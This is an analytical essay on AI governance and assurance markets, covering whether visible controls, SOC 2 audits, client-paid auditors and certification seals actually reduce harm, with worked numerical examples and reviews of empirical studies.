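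The sociologist Lauren Edelman went further and argued that firms help decide what counts as compliance. *The endogeneity of legal regulation* (Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger, 1999) examines the grievance procedures that American employers set up after civil rights laws banned discrimination. The laws gave little detail about what employers had to do. Personnel professionals recommended internal complaint procedures, and employers adopted them to reduce costs and signal compliance. Courts then began to treat the procedures as evidence of fair treatment, so having one lowered an employer's legal risk whether or not it helped employees. In 1998 the Supreme Court let employers defend themselves against some harassment claims partly by showing that the employee had unreasonably failed to use a complaint procedure.

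Edelman expected this to happen where rules are vague, outcomes are hard to measure, and a profession earns its living by interpreting the rules. AI governance meets all three conditions. Burnat and Davidson cite research suggesting something similar about the EU's AI Act. The Act leaves much of the detail of compliance to technical standards, and vendors have influence in the bodies that write them. So a register or a risk document that began as a sales aid could become part of the legal definition of a safe system. That hasn't happened yet on any scale, and regulators who know Edelman's work could try to prevent it.

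Other scholars have questioned whether Edelman's conclusion should be so pessimistic. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's 2016 book *Working Law*, objects that managers recasting the law in their own terms isn't always bad for workers. In *Structure, Agency, and Working Law*, Albiston (2019) asks under what conditions symbolic structures might be effective.

Some evidence on Albiston's question comes from Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly's 2006 study of 708 American workplaces over three decades. Measures that made somebody responsible for diversity, such as a committee or a dedicated member of staff, led to the broadest increases in the share of women and Black people in management. Diversity training was among the least effective measures. A company can show a court its committee about as easily as its training programme, so visibility didn't distinguish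 what worked from what didn't. This supports the claim that visibility is a poor guide to whether a control works, and counts against the broader claim that visible controls are generally useless.

### What sellers do about delay

The premise that sellers drop whatever delays a sale has less scholarly support than the premise about buyers. Meyer and Rowan mention in passing that safety inspectors can intolerably delay an organisation's dealings with outsiders, as one of several examples of general rules conflicting with efficiency. The premise rests mostly on ordinary incentives. A seller that loses a customer to a faster rival takes a definite loss this quarter, whereas the harm that a skipped test would have prevented is uncertain, comes later, and may fall on someone else.

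The enabler framing could add to this pressure inside a company. A head of governance who won a budget by promising faster launches is in a weak position to ask for a three-week hold. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured how often it happens.

The premise is false as a general rule about sellers. Zoom and the cloud companies that seek FedRAMP approval accepted long delays because their sales depended on doing so. A buyer can also write a test into the contract, so that a vendor that skips it loses the sale.

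Sellers still drop delays that no buyer, insurer or regulator insists on, and this weaker premise is enough for the argument if buyers rarely insist on tests they can't evaluate. But the conclusion then depends more on buyers. If a few large buyers learned to ask for adversarial test results, sellers would have a commercial reason to run slow tests and to start them early enough to keep the launch date.

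### Why visibility and speed are poor guides

The controls that are easiest to see do not necessarily prevent the most harm. Removing the refund agent's access to payroll, for example, is effective but hard for a buyer to notice, whereas FedRAMP's old remediation plans were easy to see and did little.

AI vendors often withhold the evidence that would settle the matter. Burnat and Davidson cite a 2024 study by Casper and colleagues, who argued that outsiders can't rigorously audit an advanced model just by sending it questions and reading the answers. Auditors also need its weights (the numbers that training produces), training data and evaluation logs. A vendor can publish a long safety document without releasing any of these.

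*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) makes the more radical claim that visible governance can grow while real control shrinks. In a bank that uses AI to decide on loans, engineers run the system, compliance staff interpret the regulations, lawyers manage liability, a data team looks after the datasets, and operational managers act on the results. As regulatory pressure grows, each group adds its own reviews, until it is unclear who can change the system or turn it off. If the bank bought the model from a vendor, the power to change it may lie outside the bank.

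Frimpong presents this as a hypothesis for others to test and doesn't claim that it holds everywhere. Some of it is convincing, since a committee with no power to stop a release can take up the time of people who might have found the flaw. But Frimpong names regulation as the cause and gives sales talk no part in it. To the extent that Frimpong is right, companies would accumulate visible controls even if nobody sold governance as an aid to innovation.

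A decent objection to the premise about visibility is that careful firms may find visible controls cheaper to put in place, because their logs and access lists are already in order. A certificate would then be a sign of general competence even if the certified controls did little themselves. That would help a buyer choose between two vendors, but it wouldn't help a vendor decide what to build next, because buying the certificate doesn't make a careless firm careful. The record of data breaches at hospitals offers some evidence on the size of either effect.

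### Four controls and two filters

An invented example shows how the premises combine. A vendor is about to release an AI agent whose errors and abuse have an expected cost of $1 million a year, and each week of delay costs $40,000. The vendor can add four controls, whose effects are additive. The amounts below are for the first year, in thousands of dollars.

| Control | Price | Cost of delay | Loss prevented | Net gain | Can buyers see it? |
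|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of agents | 20 | 0 | 30 | 10 | Yes |
| Approval prompt | 10 | 0 | 50 | 40 | Yes |
| Permission limits | 60 | 0 | 200 | 140 | No |
| Test that blocks release for three weeks | 80 | 120 | 350 | 150 | Partly |

Each control is worth having, and all four together yield a net gain of $340,000. If the vendor builds only what buyers can see and what doesn't delay the release, it leaves out the permission limits, because no buyer will notice them, and the test, because it takes three weeks. The remaining two controls, the register and the prompt, yield a net gain of $50,000. They prevent $80,000 of loss, whereas all four would have prevented $630,000.

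The vendor's purchases are sensible. The approval prompt returns five dollars for every dollar spent, the best ratio of the four controls. The damage comes from the controls the vendor left out. Ignoring what buyers can't see costs $140,000, and refusing to delay costs $150,000. Only the refusal to delay belongs to the strong form of the enabler framing, because buyers would overlook permission limits even if nobody had called governance an accelerator.

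Refusing to delay a release is also sometimes correct. The test prevents $350,000 of loss and costs $80,000 to run, so it is worth running only if the three-week delay costs less than $270,000, or $90,000 a week. Delay could easily cost more than that for an agent that helps people file their taxes and is ready a month before the deadline. The vendor should then release it without the test. The permission limits would still be worth $140,000, but a vendor that built only what buyers can see would leave them out.

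Simple addition overstates the test's value, because the test can't save money on a flaw that the permission limits have already made harmless. If each control instead removes its percentage of whatever loss the other three leave, the test prevents about $258,000 and stops paying for itself at about $59,000 a week. The register prevents only about $15,000 of loss with the other three in place, so it isn't worth its $20,000 cost unless the company needs it for something else, such as finding the agents it has to test.

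The vendor's decision also depends on who bears the loss. If half of it falls on customers who are never compensated, the vendor counts only $175,000 of benefit from the test, which costs $200,000 at the original $40,000 a week. The vendor will then skip the test even if neither buyers nor slogans influence its decision, although the test prevents $150,000 more loss than it costs.

### A vendor that stops at the floor

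Burnat and Davidson published a formal model of part of this argument in July 2026. In the model, a vendor makes an AI system, a buyer may deploy it, and a regulator follows fixed rules. The vendor moves first, choosing how much evidence about the system to make available to others (auditability, *t*) and how much to do to reduce harm (mitigation, *e*). The buyer sees both choices, then decides whether to adopt the system and, if so, how closely to monitor it (*m*). Harm may then occur, and the regulator can penalise the vendor only if usable evidence exists.

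When the buyer adopts, the vendor's payoff is

*B* − *c*(*t*) − *c*(*e*) − *F* · *q* · (*p* + *Δ*),

where *B* is what the vendor earns from the sale, the two *c* terms are the costs of auditability and mitigation, and *F* is the scale of penalties. The chance of harm is *q*, which equals a starting risk *θ* minus *e* and can't go below zero. The chance that the vendor's disclosures and the buyer's monitoring produce evidence is *p*, which rises with both *t* and *m*. Independent audits add further exposure, *Δ*, which the vendor can't reduce by disclosing less.

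The buyer's payoff is

*V* − *I* − *c*(*m*) − *κq* · (1 − *δp*/(1 + *s*)),

where *V* is the value of the system, *I* the cost of installing it, *κ* the buyer's exposure to harm, and *δ* the share of its losses that it could recover with good evidence. The cost of switching to another vendor is *s*. A buyer who can't credibly threaten to leave gets less out of the evidence it collects, so as *s* rises it monitors less.

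The buyer adopts whenever *t* reaches the procurement floor, the fixed minimum of evidence a vendor must show before a buyer will purchase. Going above the floor wins the vendor no extra sales, costs money, and makes it more likely that the regulator will have evidence when something goes wrong. The buyer would monitor a little less if the vendor disclosed more, but this never fully offsets the added exposure. So the vendor discloses exactly as much as the floor requires.

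The vendor spends on mitigation until one more unit would cost as much as it saves in expected penalties. When little evidence reaches the regulator, expected penalties are small, so the vendor mitigates little. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, in which the vendor exactly meets the visible requirement and mitigates less than would be best for society.

In the worked example, the chance of harm is 0.60 if the vendor does nothing, and the floor is 0.2. The best level of mitigation is 0.60, which would remove the harm entirely.

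| Setting | Switching cost | Independent audit | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching only | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and audit | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Burnat and Davidson say the numbers are illustrative, so 0.37 is not an estimate, and the pattern is more useful than the values. Even in the worst setting, the vendor does some real mitigation because the floor produces some evidence, which leads to some penalties. The fall to zero in the last row comes entirely from the audit. Burnat and Davidson calculate that audit exposure of about 0.42 would remove the harm at any switching cost, and the last row has more than twice that.

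The model assumes that buyers go by visible evidence, so it can't be used to test whether they do. The assumption is a strong one, because buyers in the model can observe how much mitigation the vendor has done before they decide, yet they adopt on auditability alone. They are closer to the buyers Meyer and Rowan described, who take credentials at face value, than to Akerlof's, who would pay for quality if they could see it. If even some buyers rewarded mitigation directly, the vendor would do more of it.

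Visible requirements are also more useful in the model than in the argument at the start of this section. A higher floor raises mitigation, because documents that satisfy a buyer can also help a regulator build a case. Burnat and Davidson don't work through a large increase, but their equations allow one. With high lock-in and no audits, a floor of about 0.92 would eliminate harm in the worked example. However, the vendor's cost of auditability would rise by about 0.40, more than the 0.37 of harm removed, even before counting the cost of the extra mitigation. A moderately higher floor looks worthwhile in this example, but a very high one doesn't. Frimpong would expect added formal requirements to weaken control beyond some point. Neither account is supported by data yet.

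No control in the model delays a release, so the model supports the premise about buyers but has no bearing on the premise about delay. It also has only one vendor and one round, which leaves out reputation. A vendor that expects to sell to the same buyers for ten years might mitigate more than this one does, or it might learn how little mitigation those buyers will accept.

### What would move the vendor off the floor

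Burnat and Davidson consider four policies that would increase mitigation, and compare them with European law.

| Policy | Effect on the vendor | Nearest EU rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit rights | Evidence no longer depends on what the vendor discloses | The AI Office's powers to evaluate models under the AI Act | Auditors may share the vendor's interest in looking rigorous |
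| Easier switching | Buyers can leave, so they monitor more | Data-transfer duties in the Digital Markets Act | Legislators didn't design these duties for AI systems |
| Incident reporting | The regulator hears of harm directly | The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents | Companies may under-report, and regulators may not follow up |
| Liability tied to harm | The vendor pays for harm even where audits and monitoring are weak | The revised Product Liability Directive | Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and causation |

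The paper calls audit rights the strongest single lever. In its equations, though, once penalties are on the same scale, a unit of exposure raises mitigation by the same amount whether it comes from audits, incident reports or liability. The ranking therefore depends on how much exposure each policy could create in practice, which the model does not estimate. Liability currently looks hard to strengthen in Europe. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in October 2025, and even that would only have made it easier for claimants to prove fault.

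Audits help only if they are independent. Burnat and Davidson warn that an audit can become proxy compliance, adding little to *Δ*, when the auditor negotiates the scope with the company or can't publish bad findings. Under many of the AI Act's rules, providers of high-risk systems can also assess themselves. More documentation from such a provider raises *t*, which the provider controls, but doesn't change *Δ*.

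None of the four policies requires anyone to delay a release. They work because a vendor that expects to pay later for harm that others discover takes more care beforehand. That should appeal to people who want governance without delay, and it may be enough for a refund agent. But penalties deter less when the harm exceeds what the vendor can pay, whereas a gate before release doesn't depend on the vendor's finances. A start-up with $5 million in the bank has much the same reason to avoid a $50 million disaster as a $5 million one, since either would bankrupt it.

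## Can buyers tell a working control from one that only looks right?

A vendor with little to lose from a disaster might still behave well if its customers could spot bad controls before signing. The market for SOC 2 reports is a good place to check whether they can, because large buyers increasingly use these reports to judge a vendor's security (Underhill, 2026, *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement*).

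Sellers mostly advertise the SOC 2 report as a way to close deals. During New York's Tech Week in June 2026, the compliance-software company Scytale hired billboards and an LED truck to warn start-ups that a prospective customer had just asked for a SOC 2 report they didn't have, according to Constantin (2026), in *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals*. Another seller, Nexurion, puts the slogan "Enterprise procurement, cleared" at the top of its page *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2*.

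### How a SOC 2 report is made

Suppose the company that makes the refund agent wants a report. It first decides what the report will cover and, for a Type 2 report, which period. Then it writes its own list of controls. The AICPA's criteria set goals, such as keeping data away from people who don't need it, and each company chooses how to meet them. The company runs those controls for the whole period, often three to twelve months, and keeps evidence that it did.

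An accounting firm tests the controls. To check that former employees lose their access, for example, the auditor can pick some names from the list of everyone who left and look up when the company closed their accounts. A less thorough auditor can just ask a manager whether this always happens. The company's management signs a statement that its description is accurate, and the auditor gives a clean, qualified or adverse opinion, or declines to give one. A Type 2 report lists the tests and any exceptions.

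The more items an auditor tests, the more likely they are to find a control that isn't working. Suppose a company fails to close one in twenty departing employees' accounts. An auditor who checks 25 of them has a 72% chance of finding at least one still open (1 − 0.95²⁵), while an auditor who checks five has a 23% chance. The cheaper audit is therefore much more likely to produce a report with no exceptions. Readers often can't tell how many accounts the auditor checked, because auditors generally have to state the number of items tested only when they find an exception.

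The company being audited picks and pays the auditor, but its customers' security and purchasing staff read the report, usually under a confidentiality agreement. *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, a February 2026 article in the AICPA's own magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, notes that the reports are restricted to people who know enough about the system to understand them. In practice, the reader may be a purchasing manager who only needs to record that the vendor has a report.

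### What the software changed

Companies used to send their auditors dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets as evidence. Over the past decade, vendors such as Vanta and Drata have built platforms that connect to a client's systems, collect the evidence automatically and show it on a dashboard. The platforms also supply template policies and task lists. Dozens of vendors now sell similar platforms.

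Much of what compliance platforms do is a real improvement. A platform with access to every account can check every day that the accounts of people who have left are closed, while a sample of 25 could miss one that is still open. Even accountants who complain about the vendors told the Journal of Accountancy that the tools make their work quicker and more efficient. The vendors are probably right that they have made SOC 2 accessible to firms that couldn't manage it before.

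Some vendors draw complaints by advertising compliance in weeks or even hours, although a Type 2 report on six months of operation can't take less than six months. Most vendors aren't accounting firms and can't sign a report, so some have built networks of accounting firms, often small ones, and send their customers to them. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said that any five of the cheapest reports are "exactly the same, with a different client logo".

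O'Brien's firm competes with those cheap auditors, as do most of the people quoted in the article. So does Wolf & Company, an audit firm whose *The Hidden Risks of Low-Cost SOC Audits* warns that low-cost providers often limit the client's choice of auditor. Accountants who charge more have an incentive to say that cheap audits are bad. But the concern about who controls the auditor doesn't depend on trusting these firms, because it follows from who pays whom.

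Auditors paid by the clients they assess always have some reason to be lenient, and a referral network can make that reason much stronger. In a hypothetical case, an accounting firm has 200 clients that each pay it $5,000 a year. If the firm found all its clients itself, an unwelcome finding might lose it one client and $5,000 a year. If a single platform referred 150 of those clients and disliked unwelcome findings, the same finding would put $750,000 a year at risk, 150 times as much.

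Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists heavy dependence on one platform's referrals and deadlines set by the platform as possible threats to an auditor's independence. Some platforms also sell the audit as part of a bundle, at a price they fix. The AICPA's code says the auditor must set the fee, and independence may be impaired if someone else effectively controls it. If safeguards can't deal with a serious threat, the auditor is supposed to decline the work.

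### Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous customer of one such platform, Delve, accused it of faking compliance for hundreds of companies (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). Delve's selling point was compliance in days instead of months. It had been through the start-up programme Y Combinator and had raised $32 million in July 2025, in a round led by the investment firm Insight Partners.

The poster alleges that Delve gave customers ready-made evidence to accept with a click, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that it drafted the auditors' tests and conclusions. The poster also alleges that over six months more than 99% of Delve's clients used one of two audit firms, which signed without checking. The accusations draw on 494 leaked reports. According to Inc.'s *The Delve scandal*, the poster noted that all the reports described the effectiveness of one security procedure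 in identical words.

Delve denied most of this in a blog post on 20 March. It said most compliance platforms let clients adopt a fixed set of controls, so overlap between reports is expected. It also said its templates were "starting points only", which customers had to review and finish. AIChief's *Delve under fire for fake compliance customer deception*, which retells reporting by TechCrunch, quotes the company as saying draft templates are not "pre-filled evidence". The poster told TechCrunch that Delve was just renaming the same thing and shifting the blame to its customers.

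Two companies that use the same cloud host and the same template policy can honestly describe a control in the same words, so identical wording doesn't settle who is right. Identical results would be harder to explain. Suppose each control fails at one company in a hundred, independently, and auditors catch every failure. A company with 80 controls then has a 45% chance of a clean report, and ten clean reports in a row should happen about once in 3,000 tries. Real auditors miss some failures, so a run of clean reports is less suspicious than this calculation suggests, but a run of several hundred would still need explaining.

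A company can make a ready-made policy true by following it, but it can't make ready-made minutes true if the meeting never happened. If the poster's account is accurate, calling the minutes a template does little to excuse them, though the customer who clicked "accept" shares the blame.

Customers reacted before investors did. The poster says that a few hundred clients received an email about leaked reports in late 2025, that Delve denied everything when asked, and that several clients then pooled what they knew. Y Combinator asked Delve to leave around 3 April 2026, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026), a post by another seller of compliance software. By then Delve had also been accused of passing off another start-up's open-source software as its own, and the message attributed to Y Combinator's chief executive mentions only broken trust, so the departure is weak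 evidence about the audits in particular. Neither an anonymous post nor an investor's decision can settle whether Delve committed fraud, which is for a court or a regulator to decide.

For the question of what buyers can tell, the most interesting part of the post is what the author admits about their own company. Delve's price started at $15,000 and fell to $6,000 when they mentioned a competitor, with a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test thrown in. Even if everything else in the bundle were free, that would be $30 an hour for skilled testers. The author noticed "many red flags" and signed anyway. They knew the template policies were inaccurate and adopted them because nobody had time to rewrite them. (The penetration test never happened, they say, though the company's public security page listed one.)

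By this account, the direct customer was only partly deceived, because it wanted a report that its own customers would accept and it got one. Those customers were misled more fully, since they saw only one report and couldn't know that hundreds of others used the same words. A template is nearly impossible to detect from a single report. Comparing reports makes it easy to spot, but confidentiality agreements keep most readers from doing that, and several hundred reports could be compared here only because they were leaked.

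A big bank is in a better position than a small buyer because it collects reports from hundreds of vendors, and could sort them by auditor and compare the test procedures in an afternoon. Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) recommends a database where buyers can look up when an audit firm last passed a peer review. Jeff Cook, another auditor quoted by the Journal of Accountancy, thinks a savvy business partner will spot a cookie-cutter report. Some will, but according to Kelly (2026), in *Boardroom*, even company boards and their internal auditors are now under pressure to tell credible reports from rubber-stamped ones, and they have far more help than a dentist buying booking software.

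### A seal that marked the worse sites

Delve's case alone can't show whether easily obtained assurance tends to attract bad sellers. The economist Benjamin Edelman (not the sociologist Lauren Edelman) studied this question in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, first circulated in 2006. TRUSTe, the best-known privacy seal on the web, charged websites for its seal and did little to verify what they told it.

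Edelman compared sites that carried TRUSTe's seal with sites that didn't, using data from SiteAdvisor, a service that ran automated tests on several hundred thousand websites. SiteAdvisor downloaded the sites' software to look for spyware and gave each site a fresh email address to see how much spam arrived. Of the sites with the seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of the sites without it. The gap remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites, so it wasn't simply due to harmless hobby pages among the sites without the seal.

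This is probably because a seal is worth most to a site that people would otherwise distrust, so if it is cheap and nobody checks, dubious sites have the strongest reason to buy it. BBBOnLine, an arm of the Better Business Bureau, vetted applicants for its privacy seal more carefully, and Edelman found that sites with that seal were slightly better than average.

In the study, TRUSTe's seal was at most a weak sign that a site was unsafe, since about 95% of the sites with the seal were fine. TRUSTe also certified privacy practices, and a site can send a lot of spam while obeying a privacy policy that allows it. Still, visitors who took the seal as a sign of safety would have been better off ignoring it. In 2014 TRUSTe settled with the US Federal Trade Commission, which alleged that the company had skipped its promised annual re-check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013.

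I expect SOC 2 to do better than TRUSTe did, because an accountant who signs a false report can lose a licence. Selection should also be weaker, because nearly every software company that sells to large businesses now needs a report. If good and bad vendors alike have one, and all of them pass, as the poster says Delve's staff boasted of their clients, then a report isn't a bad sign, but it doesn't help a buyer choose the safer vendor.

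### What the accountants propose

The AICPA has responded by checking auditors more closely and by rewriting the criteria. American accounting firms that do this work must have another firm review it, normally every three years. In May 2026 the AICPA warned reviewers that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm's timelines look unreasonable, reviewers should pull about five reports by different partners and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*.

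An ordinary buyer can't make this comparison, and it should catch the crudest template shops. Its weak point is that the audited company chooses its auditor, and the auditor then chooses its own reviewer. The AICPA's (2026) questions and answers about peer review include advice on what a firm should ask when selecting one. The AICPA does have specialists re-check some of the reviewers' conclusions, which helps.

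In a separate effort, the AICPA opened a consultation on the proposed new SOC 2 criteria on 28 October 2026, which runs until 15 January 2027. The draft merges overlapping criteria and adds points on AI, including model monitoring, data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) and prompt manipulation, which a customer might use to trick the refund agent (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). If approved, the criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027. In November the AICPA also asked for comments on how companies should describe their systems in a report (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

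None of the changes Umesh lists concerns the auditor's independence, because the criteria cover what a company's controls should achieve, while the independence rules are in the AICPA's code of conduct. The AICPA is revising parts of that code too, and its ethics committee has proposed new independence rules for accounting firms with unusual ownership structures, including private-equity investors, according to Maner Costerisan's *Peer Review Newsletter*. A better list of AI risks will give an honest auditor more to test, but it won't stop an auditor who copies last month's report from copying the new list too.

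### Auditors who don't answer to the client

The best evidence on client-pays assessment comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that required many factories to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment there with the regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to new rules.

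Plants in the comparison group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. In the other group, each plant was assigned an auditor by lottery, and the auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then remeasured the same pollutants at some of the plants without warning the auditors. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

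Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but re-measurement showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the drop came from the dirtiest ones. This is a modest change for the average plant, but it came from changing only the auditors' incentives while the pollution limits stayed the same.

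Some auditors worked both for plants that had hired them and for plants assigned to them by lottery, and they reported more honestly on the assigned plants. So the false reports came mainly from the arrangement they worked under, and replacing bad auditors with good ones would not have addressed that cause. Gujarat's regulator extended random assignment to the whole state in 2015.

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | SOC 2 |
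|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | A lottery | The vendor, sometimes steered by a platform |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The vendor, sometimes through a bundle |
| Who re-checks | Hardly anyone | Engineers who measure again | Another accounting firm, mostly from the files |
| Who acts on a bad result | The regulator | The regulator | Customers, if they read it |

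The diagnosis carries over fairly well to software. A vendor that wants a clean report can choose a lenient auditor just as a factory can, and someone reading the report can't tell whether the auditor was lenient. There is also evidence from a private market without a regulator. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied thousands of inspections of factories that supply Western brands, and found that inspectors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the inspection. The study wasn't an experiment, and factories that pay for their own inspections may differ in other ways, but the finding is consistent with this diagnosis.

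Re-checking is harder to apply to SOC 2 audits than to pollution audits. Pollution is a number with a legal limit, and an engineer can measure the same chimney again next week. A SOC 2 auditor judges whether a control that the vendor designed is suitable for that vendor, and two honest auditors may disagree. Re-checking would work best for the parts that leave a record, such as when the company closed a former employee's account, and worst for questions like whether the refund agent could be talked into doing something it shouldn't. I think someone could still re-check a good share of a typical report.

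Gujarat's regulator could shut a plant down, so an honest report gave the plant a reason to clean up. An honest SOC 2 report that lists three exceptions gives a software company a reason to fix them only if its customers care. And because SOC 2 is voluntary, nobody has the authority to make software companies pay into a common fund.

Re-checking may be the cheapest part of the experiment to copy. Re-testing one report in five, at half the price of the original audit, would add 10% to the average cost. A group of large buyers could require it before accepting reports, without any new law. The experiment doesn't show how well re-checking would work by itself, because the plants got random assignment, central payment and re-checks together. Re-checks also need a consequence, such as buyers refusing the next report from an auditor whose work fails one.

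Audited companies have some reason to want independent auditors. KPMG's *Beyond checkbox* points out that when an auditor turns out not to be independent, the company it audited is left with a report that nobody believes. But that happens only if a leak or a re-check exposes the problem, and until then a lenient auditor just costs the company less.

### Whether a weak certificate is better than none

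The best argument for cheap certificates is that many start-ups had done nothing about security before a customer asked for a report, and even a mediocre audit may make them do some basic work.

Even the post against Delve supports this. Its author complains that every employee had to spend about two hours on the process. They secured their laptops, sent in screenshots, sat through security training and started a background check. The company also scanned its systems for known weaknesses. This was real work that a ten-person start-up might otherwise never have done. It also had clear gaps, since a few laptops couldn't encrypt their disks and the company was approved anyway.

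Larger studies come from environmental management, where firms also hire and pay their own certifiers. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, found that American factories certified to ISO 14001 reduced their toxic emissions more than similar uncertified ones. The standard requires a firm to set up a system for managing its environmental effects but doesn't limit pollution. Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry, had no outside audits in its early years. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that its members improved more slowly than other chemical firms.

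Firms chose whether to join each scheme. Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for that statistically, but such corrections are never fully convincing. I still take the two studies as moderate evidence that an audit the client pays for can be much better than no audit. The Gujarat findings are consistent with this, because the audits there measured compliance with a limit that was expensive to meet, so a plant over the limit had a lot to gain from a false reading. Most SOC 2 requirements, by contrast, are cheap for a small company to meet, and turning on disk encryption is often easier than finding an auditor who will overlook its absence.

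No study seems to have followed start-ups before and after their first SOC 2 report to count how many turned on basic protections. Such a study would also need to look at the start-ups' customers, because a report can do harm by making customers less careful. Suppose a weak audit cuts a vendor's yearly chance of a breach from 10% to 8%, but its customers, reassured, hand over 2,000 records instead of 1,000. The expected loss rises from 100 records a year to 160, even though a breach is less likely.

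## Do the controls that checklists reward reduce harm?

An honest auditor can confirm that a company has every control on a checklist, but the checklist protects customers only if those controls work. Hospitals are a good place to look for evidence because American law requires them to protect patients' records, and an industry database lists the security products that most of them use.

### Security products and hospital breaches

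In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), Angst, Block and colleagues studied more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 data breaches from 2005 to 2013. They counted how many kinds of security product each hospital had, from antivirus software and firewalls to encryption and fingerprint scanners, and gave each kind equal weight. Hospitals with more kinds of product had more breaches at the start of the period, and the gap didn't close later.

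The researchers suspected that this average hid two kinds of hospital: substantive adopters, which build security into daily work, and symbolic adopters, which don't. Nobody has a list of which hospitals are which. So they used a growth mixture model, a statistical method that sorts cases into hidden groups by how they change over time. In simplified form, the model gives a hospital with *S* security products a chance *p* of a breach, *t* years after 2005, where

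log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bS* + (*c* + *dS*)*t*.

Each group has its own values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The first part, *a* + *bS*, sets the risk in 2005, and the part in brackets sets how fast it changes. Software estimates the values for two groups that best fit the breaches, and the probability that each hospital belongs to each group.

The risk of breaches rose quickly in one group of hospitals and stayed fairly flat in the other. The researchers separately checked whether group membership went with seven traits they had linked in advance to symbolic adoption. As they expected, hospitals in the group with rising risk tended to be older, smaller, for-profit, religious, slow to adopt new technology and part of smaller hospital systems. The seventh trait was being a teaching hospital, but teaching hospitals mostly fell in the other group. On this basis, the researchers called the group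 with rising risk symbolic and the other substantive.

They concluded that security products help substantive adopters after a delay of at least a year, but their tables support a weaker claim. Breach risk in the substantive group levelled off after 2006 but didn't fall, and hospitals in that group with more products still had more breaches. Each extra product was associated with about 46% higher odds of a breach in 2005 (*b* = 0.38), with no clear change afterwards. In the symbolic group, products made no clear difference in 2005, but each one added about 6% a year to the odds (*d* = 0.06). Putting these estimates into the equation for 2013 gives about 72% higher odds of a breach per extra product in the substantive group and 43% in the symbolic group. The substantive hospitals did much better overall, but their products don't appear to be the reason.

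The main weakness is that nobody observed how any hospital used its products. The model identified a group whose breaches rose quickly, so the group's poor record is unsurprising. The six traits fit the theory, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that some hospitals had old computers and little money for IT staff.

The symbolic group also can't contain much more than one hospital in 18, because its predicted risk of a breach in 2013 was about 38 percentage points above the other group's, while only 2.1% of all hospitals had a breach that year. When a hospital chain had a breach, the researchers counted every hospital in the chain as breached, because most hospitals share a patient index with the rest of their chain. A few incidents at for-profit chains could therefore account for much of the group, regardless of the chains' security practices.

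The finding about the number of products doesn't depend on the two groups, but it counts only breaches that were discovered. By one estimate that Angst and colleagues cite, that is one breach in ten. If two hospitals each suffer ten breaches, and one has a detection system and finds three while the other finds one, the first will appear to have had three times as many. Hospitals with more data to steal may also buy more protection. Kwon and Johnson, who counted breaches more narrowly, found that hospitals with more security resources had fewer incidents.

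The study is decent evidence that a buyer can't judge a hospital's security by counting its security products, but weak evidence that symbolic adoption is the reason. It also counts against the idea that visible controls are a sign of a careful organisation. Studying controls one at a time is a better way to learn which ones work.

### Phishing training

A phishing email tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. The US health department recommends that medium and large healthcare organisations give staff annual security training and send them fake phishing emails every month. Anyone who clicks the link in a fake email usually lands on a page of advice.

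*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The organisation randomly assigned staff to five groups, and each employee received one fake email a month over eight months in 2023. In four groups, people who clicked saw training. It was either a page to read or a set of questions, and its content was either general or about the email they had just received. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

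Training reduced the share of people who clicked by 1.7 percentage points on average. The wording of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about a holiday policy change, and training barely affected that figure. By the end, 56% of staff had clicked at least once.

An attacker often needs only one person to click. If each of 100 employees independently has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is above 99.9%. It is still above 99.9% if each employee's chance falls to 8.3%.

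Most people didn't read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. People who completed the interactive version were later 19% less likely to click than those who started it and stopped. But people who finish training may be more careful to begin with, so requiring everyone to finish might reduce clicks by less than 19%.

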